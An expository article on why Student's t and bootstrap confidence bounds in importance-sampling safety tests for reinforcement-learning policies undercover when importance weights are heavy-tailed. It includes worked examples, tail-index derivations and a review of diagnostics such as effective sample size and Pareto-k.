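# Undercoverage of approximate confidence intervals in importance-sampling safety tests

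## How an importance-sampling safety test works and what its δ promises

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards. The program follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation, or state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the ordered record of states, actions and rewards. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, often with later rewards discounted. The usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average return over all the trajectories it could produce.

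An importance-sampling safety test uses data from a policy already in use to evaluate a proposed replacement before anyone runs it. The policy might be a website's rule for choosing advertisements or a rule for setting the insulin doses of a patient with type 1 diabetes. Trying out a replacement in such cases may cost money or do harm. The test reweights the trajectories recorded under the old policy so that they represent the new one, computes a confidence bound on the new policy's expected return, and passes the policy only if the bound clears a threshold. The user chooses an error probability δ, commonly 5%, and a policy whose expected return is below the threshold should pass with probability at most δ. Many tests compute the bound with Student's t distribution or the bootstrap, but neither method guarantees this limit for reweighted data.

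### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

Call the policy that generated the data the behaviour policy, β, and the new policy the evaluation policy, π. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, rescale the return R(τ) of a trajectory τ to lie between 0 and 1 and write ρ(π) for the expected return of π. The importance weight of a trajectory is the probability of its actions under π divided by their probability under β, multiplied over all time steps t:

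w(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ)

The probability of a whole trajectory also depends on how the environment responds to each action, which nobody knows. Those factors are the same under both policies and cancel, so w(τ) equals P(τ|π) / P(τ|β). The weighted return w(τ)R(τ) then has the right average, even though every trajectory came from β:

E[w(τ)R(τ) | β] = Σ P(τ|β) × [P(τ|π) / P(τ|β)] × R(τ)

= Σ P(τ|π) × R(τ) = ρ(π)

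Suppose β chooses between two actions with equal probability, π chooses the first action 90% of the time, and the first action earns a return of 1 while the second earns 0. The first action has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and occurs in half of the old trajectories, so the weighted returns average 0.9, which is π's expected return. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same check on a four-by-four grid that a program has to navigate. The expected return, after rescaling, was about 0.836 for the behaviour policy, which moved at random, and about 0.900 for the evaluation policy. The weighted returns of 500,000 random trajectories averaged 0.900, although about 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero.

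The derivation requires that β be able to take every action that π might take. If β never takes an action, the old data contain no trajectories with that action, so the sum omits them. Since returns on this scale are never negative, the omission can only lower the average, and Thomas and colleagues show that their lower bound stays valid without the condition. A test that limits an expected cost lacks this protection, because a missing trajectory makes the new policy look less harmful than it is.

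### From data to verdict

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses the weighted returns in a complete procedure. The user supplies the trajectories, a threshold ρ₀ and an error probability δ. In the paper's experiments, ρ₀ is an estimate of the current policy's performance and δ is 0.05, so a pass amounts to 95% confidence that the new policy is no worse than the old one.

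The algorithm puts one fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set. It searches for a single candidate policy on the training set. For each policy it considers, it forecasts the lower bound that the later test would compute from the larger test set. It chooses the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose forecast reaches ρ₀, or the policy with the highest forecast if none does. It then computes the candidate's weighted returns on the test set and uses them to derive a one-sided lower bound L on ρ(π). If L is at least ρ₀, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

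The procedure works with any method for computing L, and Thomas and colleagues try three. The first uses a concentration inequality, a theorem that bounds how far an average can be from its expected value. The second uses Student's t, which assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. The third, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies.

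A poor search for a candidate policy reduces improvement but does not affect the safety guarantee. With few trajectories, the algorithm tends to overfit, choosing a candidate that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues make this less common by searching only among mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. The guarantee would hold for a candidate from any source, as long as the test set was not used to produce it.

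That proviso is the reason for the split. If a search tests two policies on the same trajectories, and each test can wrongly pass its policy with probability δ, the chance that a bad policy gets through can reach 2δ. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues give the general upper bound for an algorithm that may return any policy its data lead it to believe safe, which is δ times the number of policies, capped at 1. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 with twenty policies, and a real search covers far more. The proof of unbiasedness also fails, because it holds π fixed while averaging over trajectories. If the search picked π because it looked good on these trajectories, their weighted returns will tend to overstate ρ(π).

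Thomas and colleagues also describe an incremental version that runs the test in successive rounds. The variant they recommend breaks the rule by reusing old test trajectories after they have influenced which policy is tested. They expect their concentration inequality to be conservative enough to far outweigh the resulting error. This is plausible for that inequality, but their experiments also run the variant with Student's t and BCa, which have no proven margin to absorb the error. Even with fresh data in every round, the guarantee covers only one round at a time, so over k rounds the chance of at least one bad pass can grow to kδ.

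### Nominal and actual error

The δ that the user enters is the nominal error rate. The actual error rate of a lower bound L is the probability, over repeated data sets, that L lies above ρ(π). Coverage is one minus the actual error rate, and a bound undercovers when its coverage is below 1 − δ. Because the bound is one-sided, an L far below ρ(π) wastes data but counts as correct, and an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" never makes an error. For a cost, such as the frequency of dangerously low blood sugar, the test needs an upper bound, which is wrong when it lies below the true expected cost.

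If the bound L has coverage of 1 − δ, a policy with ρ(π) below ρ₀ passes with probability at most δ. Such a policy passes only if L is at least ρ₀, which means L is above ρ(π) and the bound is wrong. A low rate of bad passes does not imply that the bound has this coverage. When a policy is much worse than ρ₀, L may exceed ρ(π) in a large share of data sets and still not reach ρ₀. An experiment that counts only the bad policies that passed can therefore show a low error rate for a bound that undercovers.

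The promise is about the procedure that computes the bound, though people easily misread it as a probability about a single computed bound. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who computes, for an executive, a 95% lower bound of 0.8 on a new policy's performance, ρ(π). If the researcher could collect fresh data many times and recompute the bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or below ρ(π). The researcher cannot correctly report that the policy will achieve at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because once the data are in, 0.8 and ρ(π) are both fixed numbers and the policy either achieves at least 0.8 or does not.

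The promise also doesn't mean that 95% of the policies that pass are good. If a search is so poor that it proposes only bad candidates, about five out of 100 data sets may still lead to a pass. The promise allows this, even though all five of the passed policies are bad. As Thomas and colleagues put it, calling a policy safe in this sense is a statement about one's belief given the data, not about the policy itself.

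### Exact bounds, approximate bounds and the words for them

An exact bound has an actual error rate that is proved to be at most δ at every sample size, under stated assumptions. The main assumptions here are that trajectories are independent and that the environment's rules do not change. The bound can be conservative, with an error rate well below δ. An approximate bound needs a further assumption that is typically false for the data at hand, such as that the average of the weighted returns is exactly normally distributed. Under the central limit theorem, the distribution of this average approaches normal as the number of trajectories grows, if the variance is finite, but the theorem does not establish how many trajectories are enough. Thomas therefore describes Student's t and BCa as attempts to achieve an error rate of about δ, rather than to keep it at or below δ.

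The 2015 policy-improvement paper calls an algorithm "safe" if the probability that it proposes a policy performing below the threshold is at most δ, and "semi-safe" if that guarantee depends on "a false but reasonable assumption". The procedure is safe with the concentration inequality and semi-safe with Student's t or BCa. The 2019 *Science* paper extends the idea beyond expected return to any user-defined measure of undesirable behaviour, and beyond reinforcement learning to regression and classification. It calls algorithms that meet their probability limits "Seldonian", after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon, and those that rely on "reasonable but false assumptions, such as appeals to the central limit theorem" "quasi-Seldonian".

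Thomas and colleagues ask researchers who use the later term to state the false assumptions openly, since a user may not know of them, and to aim for an error rate near or below δ on most problems. They also rule out declaring that an algorithm based on Student's t is Seldonian for problems where the average is exactly normal, when the designer knows that real problems only come close. Neither term limits how far the actual error rate can exceed δ. A semi-safe test with δ = 0.05 could have an actual error rate of 6% or 40%, and the label would fit in either case if the assumption seemed reasonable.

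### Why people accept them anyway

Exact bounds need a lot of data because they have to hold for every distribution that their assumptions allow, including ones whose largest values have not yet appeared in the sample. In the 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues concede that on some problems every Seldonian algorithm may need an impractical amount of data before it can return a solution.

The 2015 experiments included Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill. With 50 trajectories, the procedure using the concentration inequality never changed the policy. It found improvements at 900, or at 400 with the more careful search. Student's t needed fewer trajectories, and BCa needed the fewest. Thomas and colleagues report that the incremental version with BCa found improvements from as few as 50. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods jumped to an optimal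 policy, and the choice of bound no longer mattered. Needing only 50 would appeal to an organisation that gathers one trajectory per patient. Part of the reduction is real efficiency, because the exact bound was far more cautious than δ required. But a looser test also passes policies sooner, and we can't tell from the number of trajectories alone how much of the reduction comes from each.

Thomas and colleagues defend this trade-off in two ways. First, they point out that medical researchers commonly use BCa to analyse their results, and they cite two studies on predicting coronary heart disease. Thomas goes further and suggests that BCa may be reliable enough even for high-risk applications, while granting that its error rate can exceed δ for some distributions. This precedent shows that experts trust BCa on clinical data, but it supports using BCa in safety tests only if weighted returns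 resemble clinical data, and often they do not. In a simplified Mountain Car, Thomas and colleagues found an average weighted return of 0.191 over 100,000 trajectories and a largest value of around 316. That is over 1,600 times the average, a far more extreme value than a clinical measurement such as blood pressure can produce.

The other defence of approximate intervals is that every bound in this family, including the exact ones, assumes stationarity. This means that the new policy will run in the same environment that produced the data. As examples of this assumption failing, Thomas gives a robot whose joints have worn since the data were collected and bacteria that have become resistant to a treatment. When the environment changes like this, the exact guarantee is only approximate too, and the false assumption of normality may be minor by comparison.

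The stationarity defence is a sound warning against trusting exact bounds too much, but a weaker justification for approximate ones. The errors from drift and from the approximation can add up, and an exact bound at least removes the second. More trajectories bring the average of the weighted returns closer to normal but do not remove drift, and Thomas makes the argument with data sets of thousands or hundreds of thousands of trajectories in mind. Approximate bounds are attractive because they can pass policies with only 50 trajectories. At that size the average may not be close to normal, and the bootstrap can only resample what those 50 contain. The defence is therefore strongest when the user has enough data to use an exact bound.

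## Why importance weights have heavy tails

The average of 50 weighted returns can be far from normally distributed because an importance weight is a product, with one factor π(a|s)/β(a|s) for each step. Averaged over the actions that β takes, this factor is 1 in every state, so the average weight of a whole trajectory is also 1, whatever its length. The spread of the weights, however, can grow with length. If the factors are independent from step to step, the average squared weight is the product of the average squared factors, which exceed 1 wherever the policies differ. If the average squared factor is 1.64 at every step, the average squared weight after T steps is 1.64ᵀ.

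Most weights, however, shrink exponentially towards zero as trajectories get longer, because the logarithm of a weight is a sum of log ratios that are negative on average under β wherever the policies differ. A few increasingly rare and large weights keep the average at 1. In a real task the ratios depend on the state and are not independent, but the same pattern holds as long as the two policies keep disagreeing along the trajectory.

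### Twenty steps with two actions

In the earlier example, β picks each of two actions with probability 0.5 and π picks the first with probability 0.9. If this choice is repeated for 20 steps, each choice of the first action multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each choice of the second multiplies it by 0.2. A trajectory that contains the first action k times has weight 1.8ᵏ × 0.2²⁰⁻ᵏ, so replacing one second action with a first makes the weight nine times larger. Under β, k has the same distribution as the number of heads in 20 fair coin tosses.

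| First actions | Weight | Share of β's trajectories | Share of the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | at most 0.00004 | 58.8% | under 0.001% |
| 11–15 | 0.0003 to 2.2 | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| 16 | 19 | 0.46% | 9.0% |
| 17 | 175 | 0.11% | 19.0% |
| 18 | 1,574 | 0.018% | 28.5% |
| 19 | 14,165 | 0.0019% | 27.0% |
| 20 | 127,482 | 0.0001% | 12.2% |

The last column also gives the frequency of each kind of trajectory under π, since reweighting turns β's frequencies into π's.

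The median weight is about 0.00004. Trajectories with at least 16 first actions make up 0.59% of the data but contribute 96% of the average weight. A data set of 100 trajectories has a probability of 0.9941¹⁰⁰, or 0.55, of containing none of them. In such a data set, no weight exceeds 2.2, and the weights average about 0.04 instead of 1. If every trajectory had a return of 1, the tester would most likely estimate π's expected return at a few hundredths, when the true value is 1.

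The variance is 1.64²⁰ − 1, or about 19,800, and depends on even rarer trajectories than the average does. The sequence of 20 first actions is one of 1,048,576 sequences that are equally likely under β, yet it contributes 78% of the average squared weight. Sequences with 19 first actions contribute another 19%. In 98% of data sets with 1,000 trajectories, neither kind of sequence appears, so the sample variance misses almost all of the true variance.

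The skewness of the weights, a measure of asymmetry that is 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential one, is about 730. Averaging over n trajectories divides the skewness by √n, so it is still 73 for an average of 100 weights, and reducing it to 1 takes about 530,000 trajectories. Longer trajectories make the weights even more skewed. At 40 steps, the median weight is about a billionth and the maximum is about 16 billion.

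A test averages weighted returns. Multiplying a weight by a return between 0 and 1 can thin the tail only if returns are low in the trajectories with the largest weights. Returns in those trajectories are usually high, because a search proposes π for favouring trajectories with high returns. The extreme weighted return in the 2015 Mountain Car data fits this pattern.

### When the variance is infinite

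With finitely many actions and a fixed number of steps, the weights have a maximum as long as β can take every action that π takes. Their variance is then finite, and the central limit theorem applies eventually. Continuous actions can remove the maximum. Suppose both policies draw an action a, such as the force a motor applies, from normal distributions with mean 0 and variances σ_β² and σ_π². The weight of one action is

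w(a) = (σ_β/σ_π) × exp[(a²/2)(1/σ_β² − 1/σ_π²)]

If π has the smaller variance, the weight never exceeds σ_β/σ_π. If π has the larger variance, the weight grows without limit as a moves away from the mean, into a region that β rarely visits. The average squared weight under β is the integral of π(a)²/β(a), and this integrand is proportional to

exp[−a²(1/σ_π² − 1/(2σ_β²))]

The integral is finite only if the inner bracket is positive, which requires σ_π² < 2σ_β². *Post-stratified importance sampling* (Yao and Tikhonov, 2026) uses this case to show that a modest mismatch of scale is enough to make the variance infinite. This happens once the standard deviation of π is about 41% larger than that of β.

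The same formula yields the tail index α, the power in the approximation P(w > x) ≈ x^(−α) for large x. The weight exceeds x roughly when a² exceeds 2 ln(x) / (1/σ_β² − 1/σ_π²). Under β, the probability that a² exceeds a large value u falls like exp(−u/(2σ_β²)). Putting the first expression in place of u gives, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor,

α = σ_π² / (σ_π² − σ_β²)

A distribution with tail index α has finite moments only of orders below α, so the weights have finite variance only if α is above 2, which is again the condition σ_π² < 2σ_β². α is 3 when π has 1.5 times the variance of β, 2 when it has twice the variance, and 1.5 when it has three times the variance. α is always above 1 because the average weight is finite.

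Even when the weights have finite variance, that variance can be very large over many steps. If the target policy has 1.9 times the variance of the sampling policy, just below the limit at which the weights' variance becomes infinite, the average squared weight after 20 independent steps is about 16 million. A difference in means alone never makes the weights' variance infinite, but if the two policies have equal variances and means one standard deviation apart, the average squared weight after 20 steps is e²⁰, about 485 million.

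The variance can also be infinite with only two actions if trajectories have no maximum length. Suppose the trajectory in the two-action example continues after each step with probability c. The average squared weight is then a sum over all lengths T, with terms proportional to (1.64c)ᵀ, which is infinite once c reaches 0.61. At that value the average trajectory has only 2.6 steps.

With a few thousand trajectories, it often makes little difference whether the weights have infinite variance or are bounded but enormous. In a tail with index 2, the border of infinite variance, weights nine times larger are 81 times rarer. In the 20-step example, each additional first action makes the weight nine times larger, but getting at least 17 is only 4.6 times rarer than getting at least 16, and getting all 20 is 21 times rarer than getting at least 19. The tail therefore falls more slowly than the border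 case all the way to its maximum. Because the weights are bounded, the average eventually becomes normal, but only when the data contain the largest weight many times, which here takes many millions of trajectories.

### A log of 21 million advertisements

Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019), in *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*, found a tail of this kind in a public log of display advertisements from the company Criteo. Each record holds one decision and the probability that Criteo's system gave the advertisement it chose, so each weight is a single ratio, not a product of ratios. Even so, the largest weight among 21 million records was 49,000.

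One of the policies they evaluated picks advertisements uniformly at random. Its estimated click rate per 10,000 advertisements was 44.7 ± 2.1 on the test part of the log and 52.6 ± 18.7 on the training part. Ma and colleagues trace the difference to the one record with the weight of 49,000, which is in the training part. The interval from the test part excludes the training estimate, but it is narrow, so a tester who had only that part would have had no warning from its width.

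Ma and colleagues measured how fast the estimates converge by drawing 10,000 to 100,000 subsamples at each of several sizes and tracking how the error shrank as the subsamples grew. With finite variance, the error should eventually shrink like n^(−0.5), the rate that ordinary confidence intervals assume. The error in the average weight shrank more slowly, at about n^(−0.3), so halving it takes ten times as much data instead of four times. Capping the weights at 500 restored a rate of about n^(−0.5) but introduced a bias of 7–8%.

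Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, links such exponents to the tail index for averages divided by the sum of the weights. The error shrinks at the square-root rate if and only if the expected squared weight is finite. If the weights have a tail index p between 1 and 2, the error shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/p)), under some further conditions and up to a slowly varying factor. An exponent of 0.3 therefore corresponds to a tail index of about 1.4, which is well below 2, so the weights have infinite variance.

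Ma and colleagues conclude that the variance is unbounded. A finite log cannot prove this, because bounded weights can look the same below their maximum, as they do in the 20-step example. Whether or not the weights are bounded, the slow rate meant that intervals based on the central limit theorem had the wrong width at the subsample sizes studied. Ma and colleagues reject the intervals in an earlier analysis of the same log for this reason.

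### How many trajectories are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of trajectories needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions, meaning the average log weight over trajectories from π. This is often far lower than the number suggested by the variance. The estimate is likely to be wrong with far fewer than exp(D) trajectories, even when every return is 1, and likely to be accurate with far more, provided the return is not too variable under π. Both results assume that the log weights of trajectories from π are close to their average.

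Their first worked case is the binomial distribution, which covers the 20-step example. There D is 20 × (0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or 7.36, so exp(D) is about 1,570 trajectories. The calculation from the variance gives about 19,800. But the threshold is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. The log weights of π's trajectories have a standard deviation of 2.95, or a factor of 19 in either direction, so the result places the threshold only between about 80 and 30,000 trajectories.

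In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) close this gap with an exact condition. They study estimates of a probability as the problem and the number of trajectories n change together. When the event is certain, the estimate is the average weight, and it converges to 1 if and only if the weight of a trajectory from π, divided by n, tends to zero. As a rule of thumb, n has to be large compared with the weights of trajectories from π. In the example, a trajectory from π typically has 18 first actions and a weight of 1,574, which matches exp(D). But 39% of π's trajectories have weights above 14,000, so a data set of 1,570 trajectories is too small to be safe. Several hundred thousand would be safer.

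The required sample size rises when the test concerns a particular event, such as a harm. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that D must then be computed from only those trajectories of π in which the event happens. Suppose harm occurs only if the program takes the first action all 20 times. π does this in 12% of its trajectories and β in one out of 1,048,576, so the required sample size rises from about 1,570 to about a million. A dataset could therefore be large enough to estimate expected return reasonably accurately but far too small to estimate the probability of harm.

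### Warning signs and their blind spots

Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that exp(D) is of little practical use, because calculating it requires detailed knowledge of the distribution the tester is trying to learn about. Testers usually have to judge from the weights in their own data. A common method is to estimate the variance of the average and trust the result once the estimated variance is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is flawed in principle. For any tolerance, there is a number of trajectories at which the estimated variance will probably be below the tolerance whatever the two policies are, even though some pairs of policies need arbitrarily more data for an accurate result. Their upper bound for that number is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem has little bearing on real data sets. In a more telling simulation, they reweighted 100 fair coin tosses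 to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small as the sample grew to a million, giving a false picture of the actual error.

Effective sample size expresses the same variance as a number of trajectories. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) gives it as n divided by one plus the variance of the weights, when the weights average 1. It approximates how many trajectories from π would give the same precision. Testers compute it from data as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the 20-step example, the true value for 100 trajectories is 0.005. The computed value can never be less than 1, and in a data set without large weights it is usually in the low single digits, which is low enough to worry a careful tester but still hundreds of times too high. If testers then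 sample a trajectory with a weight of 175, the computed value drops to about 1, even though the data have become more informative.

The Pareto-k statistic measures the shape of the tail. Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest fifth of the weights, or to the largest 3√n if that is fewer. The fitted shape k estimates 1/α, so a value below 0.5 indicates finite variance. They found that convergence slows gradually as k rises, without an abrupt change at 0.5, and they recommend a warning above 0.7. The exponent from the Criteo log corresponds to a k of about 0.7, which is at the warning threshold.

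Pareto-k extrapolates from the visible part of the tail, so it can indicate large weights that the data do not contain. It would probably do so in the 20-step example, where even the ordinary weights differ by many orders of magnitude. But it can describe the tail only as far as the sample reaches. In one simulation, Vehtari and colleagues compared three pairs of distributions whose estimates at 100 draws were almost the same (0.66, 0.66 and 0.64). With many more draws, the estimates became 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28. The small samples had made two of the tails look heavier than they were, a cautious error. A small sample can also make a tail look too light if the large weights come from a rare action that does not appear in the data.

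Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different statistic, the largest weight's share of the sum of all weights. They suggest trusting the estimate when the expected value of this share is below a limit such as 1%. In their coin simulation, the share detected the problem that the estimated variance had missed. Yao and Tikhonov consider both this share and Pareto-k more stable than effective sample size and useful for deciding whether to trust an estimate at all. However, they point out that neither gives a calibrated confidence interval.

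Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a counterexample to their own statistic, and the other two statistics fail on it as well. In terms of policies, suppose a trajectory has one step, and β takes a certain action once in 1,000 times while π takes it about half the time. The weight is 500.5 for the rare action and 0.5 for everything else. A data set of 200 trajectories lacks the rare action with probability 0.82, and all its weights are then equal. The effective sample size is 200, the maximum, the largest weight has a share of 0.5%, and there is no tail for a Pareto fit to detect. The expected share would be higher because it averages over data sets that include the rare action, but a tester with one fixed log sees only one value of the share.

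In that case the average weight would reveal the problem, since it should be close to 1 and is 0.5. This check requires no extra work, and an average far below 1 is good evidence that large weights are missing, but an average near 1 is only weak evidence that they are present. On the test part of the Criteo log, the average weight for the uniform policy was 0.983, even though the estimated click rate was well below the estimate from the training part. The check is weakest for rare harms. If π takes a dangerous action 2% of the time and β takes it once in 10,000 times, there is a 98% chance that 200 trajectories will not include it. The average weight is then 0.98, which looks like ordinary noise, and if only that action causes harm, the estimated harm is zero.

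## Student's t intervals when the large weights are missing

A confidence interval should be wide enough to allow for a poor estimate. The width of a Student's t interval depends on the spread of the data. When the large weights are missing, the estimate is poor and the spread is too small, so the interval is centered in the wrong place and is too narrow to reach the true value.

### The bound and its premises

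For n weighted returns with average X̄ and sample standard deviation s, the one-sided t bounds on the expected return ρ(π) are

L = X̄ − t × s/√n (lower bound)

U = X̄ + t × s/√n (upper bound)

Here t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. At δ = 0.05, t is 1.73 for 20 trajectories and 1.66 for 100, and it falls towards the normal distribution's 1.645 as n grows. The larger value at small n compensates for using s in place of the unknown true standard deviation. For the forecasts in their candidate search, Thomas and colleagues compute X̄ and s from the training set but use the test set's size for n, so anything missing from the training trajectories is also missing from the forecast.

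The t statistic, T = (X̄ − ρ(π)) / (s/√n), determines whether a bound is wrong. The lower bound L lies above ρ(π) when T is greater than t, and the upper bound U lies below ρ(π) when T is less than −t. If T follows Student's distribution, each error has probability δ.

Student's t interval requires the trajectories to be independent. Reweighting preserves independence because each weight depends only on its own trajectory. The weighted returns also need a finite variance, since s estimates their standard deviation. The variance may not be finite if actions are continuous or trajectories can be arbitrarily long.

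The assumption that usually fails is that X̄ is close to normally distributed and s is close to the true standard deviation. X̄ can't be exactly normal because it averages weighted returns that lie between 0 and some maximum, while a normal variable can be negative. The assumption becomes roughly true once n is large enough, but with heavy-tailed weights that can take millions of trajectories.

### An average and a spread that are both too low

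If every trajectory in the 20-step example has a cost of 1, the true expected cost is 1 and each weighted cost equals its weight. In the 55% of 100-trajectory data sets that lack the large weights, X̄ is about 0.04 and s is about 0.26, while the true standard deviation is 141. The 95% upper bound is 0.04 + 1.66 × 0.26/10, or about 0.09, which is less than a tenth of the true cost. With the true standard deviation in place of s, the bound would be about 23. That is too high to be useful to a tester, but it is above the true cost, so the low average would not make the bound fail if s were accurate.

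The bound also fails if the data contain one or two weights of 19 and nothing larger, since U is then usually about 0.56 or 0.89. Altogether it fails in about 87% of data sets, when the nominal error rate is 5%. The variance is finite, so more trajectories do help, but slowly:

| Trajectories | Actual error rate of the 95% upper t bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 25% |

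The lower bound, L, behaves quite differently. If one weighted return w is so large that the rest hardly count, X̄ and s/√n are both about w/n, so L is about (1 − t) × w/n, which is negative. The huge weight makes the estimate far too high, but it widens the interval by even more. L can be above zero only if the data contain at least three large weights of similar size, and it usually takes more than that for L to be above the true value. With 100 trajectories in the 20-step example, this almost never happens.

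### The correction for skewness

The link between X̄ and s leads to a simple formula for the error rate. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives the first-order approximation to the distribution of T, where κ is the skewness of a single observation and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of a standard normal variable:

P(T ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + κ(2x² + 1)φ(x) / (6√n)

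Putting in the critical values gives the actual error rates of the two bounds:

lower bound: δ − κ(2t² + 1)φ(t) / (6√n)

upper bound: δ + κ(2t² + 1)φ(t) / (6√n)

If the data are skewed to the right, κ is positive. The lower bound then errs less often than δ, and the upper bound errs more often. T is then skewed to the left, twice as strongly as X̄ is skewed to the right. At δ = 0.05, with the large-sample value t = 1.645, the correction is about 0.11κ/√n.

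Even mild skewness affects the interval's error rates until the sample is large. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, and it needs more than 4,578 observations to bring the error in each tail of a two-sided 95% interval within a tenth of its nominal 2.5%. In the 20-step example the skewness is about 730, so the correction to the upper bound's error rate is about 80/√n. With 100,000 trajectories this predicts an error rate of 30%, not far from the 25% in the table. With 100 trajectories it predicts a meaningless error rate above 800%, because the formula is a small adjustment that works only when the average is already nearly normal. The formula is more useful for estimating when the t bound becomes acceptable. The tester needs about 64 million trajectories for the upper bound's error rate to drop to 6%.

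The two corrections have opposite signs, so they cancel in a two-sided interval. *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion* (2021) notes that, in general, skewness distorts one-sided tests at this order but not two-sided ones. A smaller error remains, which *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall* (2025) derives from the skewness and the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the distribution's tails are. A two-sided interval can therefore have good overall coverage while nearly all its errors fall on one side. A safety test uses only one side, so two-sided coverage may be of little help in judging it.

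According to *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025), t intervals tend to be conservative when the data are symmetric and have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Extreme values on either side of the average widen the interval, and their effects on the estimate cancel on average. Importance weights have a long tail only on the high side, so a sample that misses the large weights gives both an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

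### The gamma simulation

Thomas and colleagues tested the t bound by simulation on a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100. They computed 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 values and counted how often the bound exceeded the mean in 100,000 trials. The t bound was conservative for small samples, and its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The BCa bootstrap's error rate was around 5% at every sample size, and the bound from their concentration inequality never exceeded the mean.

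Thomas repeated the simulation for his dissertation with a million trials and samples as small as five. The t bound behaved as before. The error rate of BCa was now visibly above 5%, though still close to it for most sample sizes. On this distribution, two exact inequalities made no errors in any trial, although δ allows an error rate of 5%.

The skewness correction accounts for the t curve. This gamma distribution has a skewness of 1.41, so the predicted error rate of the lower bound is 1.5% with 20 values, 3.9% with 200 and 4.7% with 2,000. The simulation covers only lower bounds, but for an upper bound the correction predicts an error rate of 8.5% with 20 values. A tester who wanted to keep a quantity low would therefore have seen the curve approach 5% from above.

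Thomas and colleagues chose this distribution because they thought its upper tail was heavy like that of weighted returns, but the resemblance is weak. A value from the gamma distribution exceeds ten times the mean about once in 23 million draws, whereas the largest weighted return in their Mountain Car data was over 1,600 times the average. A sample of 20 gamma values gives a fair idea of the whole distribution, so the simulation never produces the situation in which t does worst. The simulation is decent evidence that t lower bounds are cautious when the skewness is mild, but it is no evidence either way about upper bounds on reweighted data. Thomas and colleagues warn that the caution they observed is "not a real guarantee" and that the error rate can sometimes exceed δ.

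### When more data does not help

If the variance is finite, the t bound's coverage approaches its nominal level as the sample grows, but this takes more data as the tail index α approaches 2. *Berry-Esseen bounds for self-normalized martingales* (2017) quotes a theorem of Bentkus and Götze that bounds the rate. If the data have a finite moment of order 2 + d, for some d between 0 and 1, the largest gap between the distribution of T and the normal distribution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−d/2). With a tail index of 2.2, d has to be below 0.2, so the guaranteed rate is no better than n^(−0.1). Halving the guaranteed error then takes about a thousand times as much data. In the earlier example of two normal policies, the tail index is 2.2 when the new policy has 1.83 times the variance of the old one.

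*Weak convergence of self-normalized partial sums processes* (2012) recounts work by Giné, Götze and Mason and by Chistyakov and Götze showing that T still converges to a fixed distribution when the tail index α is below 2 and the variance is infinite, but that distribution isn't normal. This is because, at every n, some weights are too rare to appear among the n trajectories. Their contribution to the expected return shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/α)). The width of the interval, which is proportional to s/√n, shrinks at the same rate because s keeps growing. The typical shortfall in X̄ therefore stays the same multiple of the width at every sample size. A tester who collects more data gets a better estimate and a narrower interval, but the error rate never falls to δ.

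Egger, Ji and Wang (2026), in *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows*, calculated the undercoverage for a regression method that economists use on trade between countries. Nominal 95% two-sided intervals had a limiting coverage of 92% at a tail index of 1.8, 89% at 1.5 and 84% at 1.2. In their simulations of trade data, with 2,000 repetitions per case, coverage at an index of 1.2 was 80.3% with 2,450 pairs of countries, 79.9% with 5,550 and 80.7% with 9,900, so four times as much data made almost no difference. Coverage fell to between 75.6% and 77.3% when the regression estimated the effect of a measure, such as an embargo, that applied to only 2% of pairs.

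These numbers don't carry over directly to weighted returns. They describe two-sided intervals in a regression, and Egger and colleagues say the calculated case has symmetric multipliers, for which t intervals would normally be conservative. *Studentized inference in randomized experiments when a few units dominate the outcome* (Chen, Kiesel and Woody, 2026) simulated experiments with symmetric heavy-tailed errors at the same three tail indices. When the errors were the same with and without treatment and half the units received the treatment, average coverage was between 95.5% and 97.3%. Coverage evidently depends on the asymmetry of the data as well as the tail index. Weighted returns are never negative, so their heavy tail is all on one side, and an upper bound on a reweighted cost may well have lower coverage than the trade figures.

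Chen and colleagues' main results concern experiments in which a few units, such as patients with enormous medical bills, account for much of the variation however large the experiment becomes. If half of the units are treated, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can't fall below about 42% in the long run, whatever the outcomes are. If the treatment and control groups differ in size, coverage can fall to the smaller group's share of the units.

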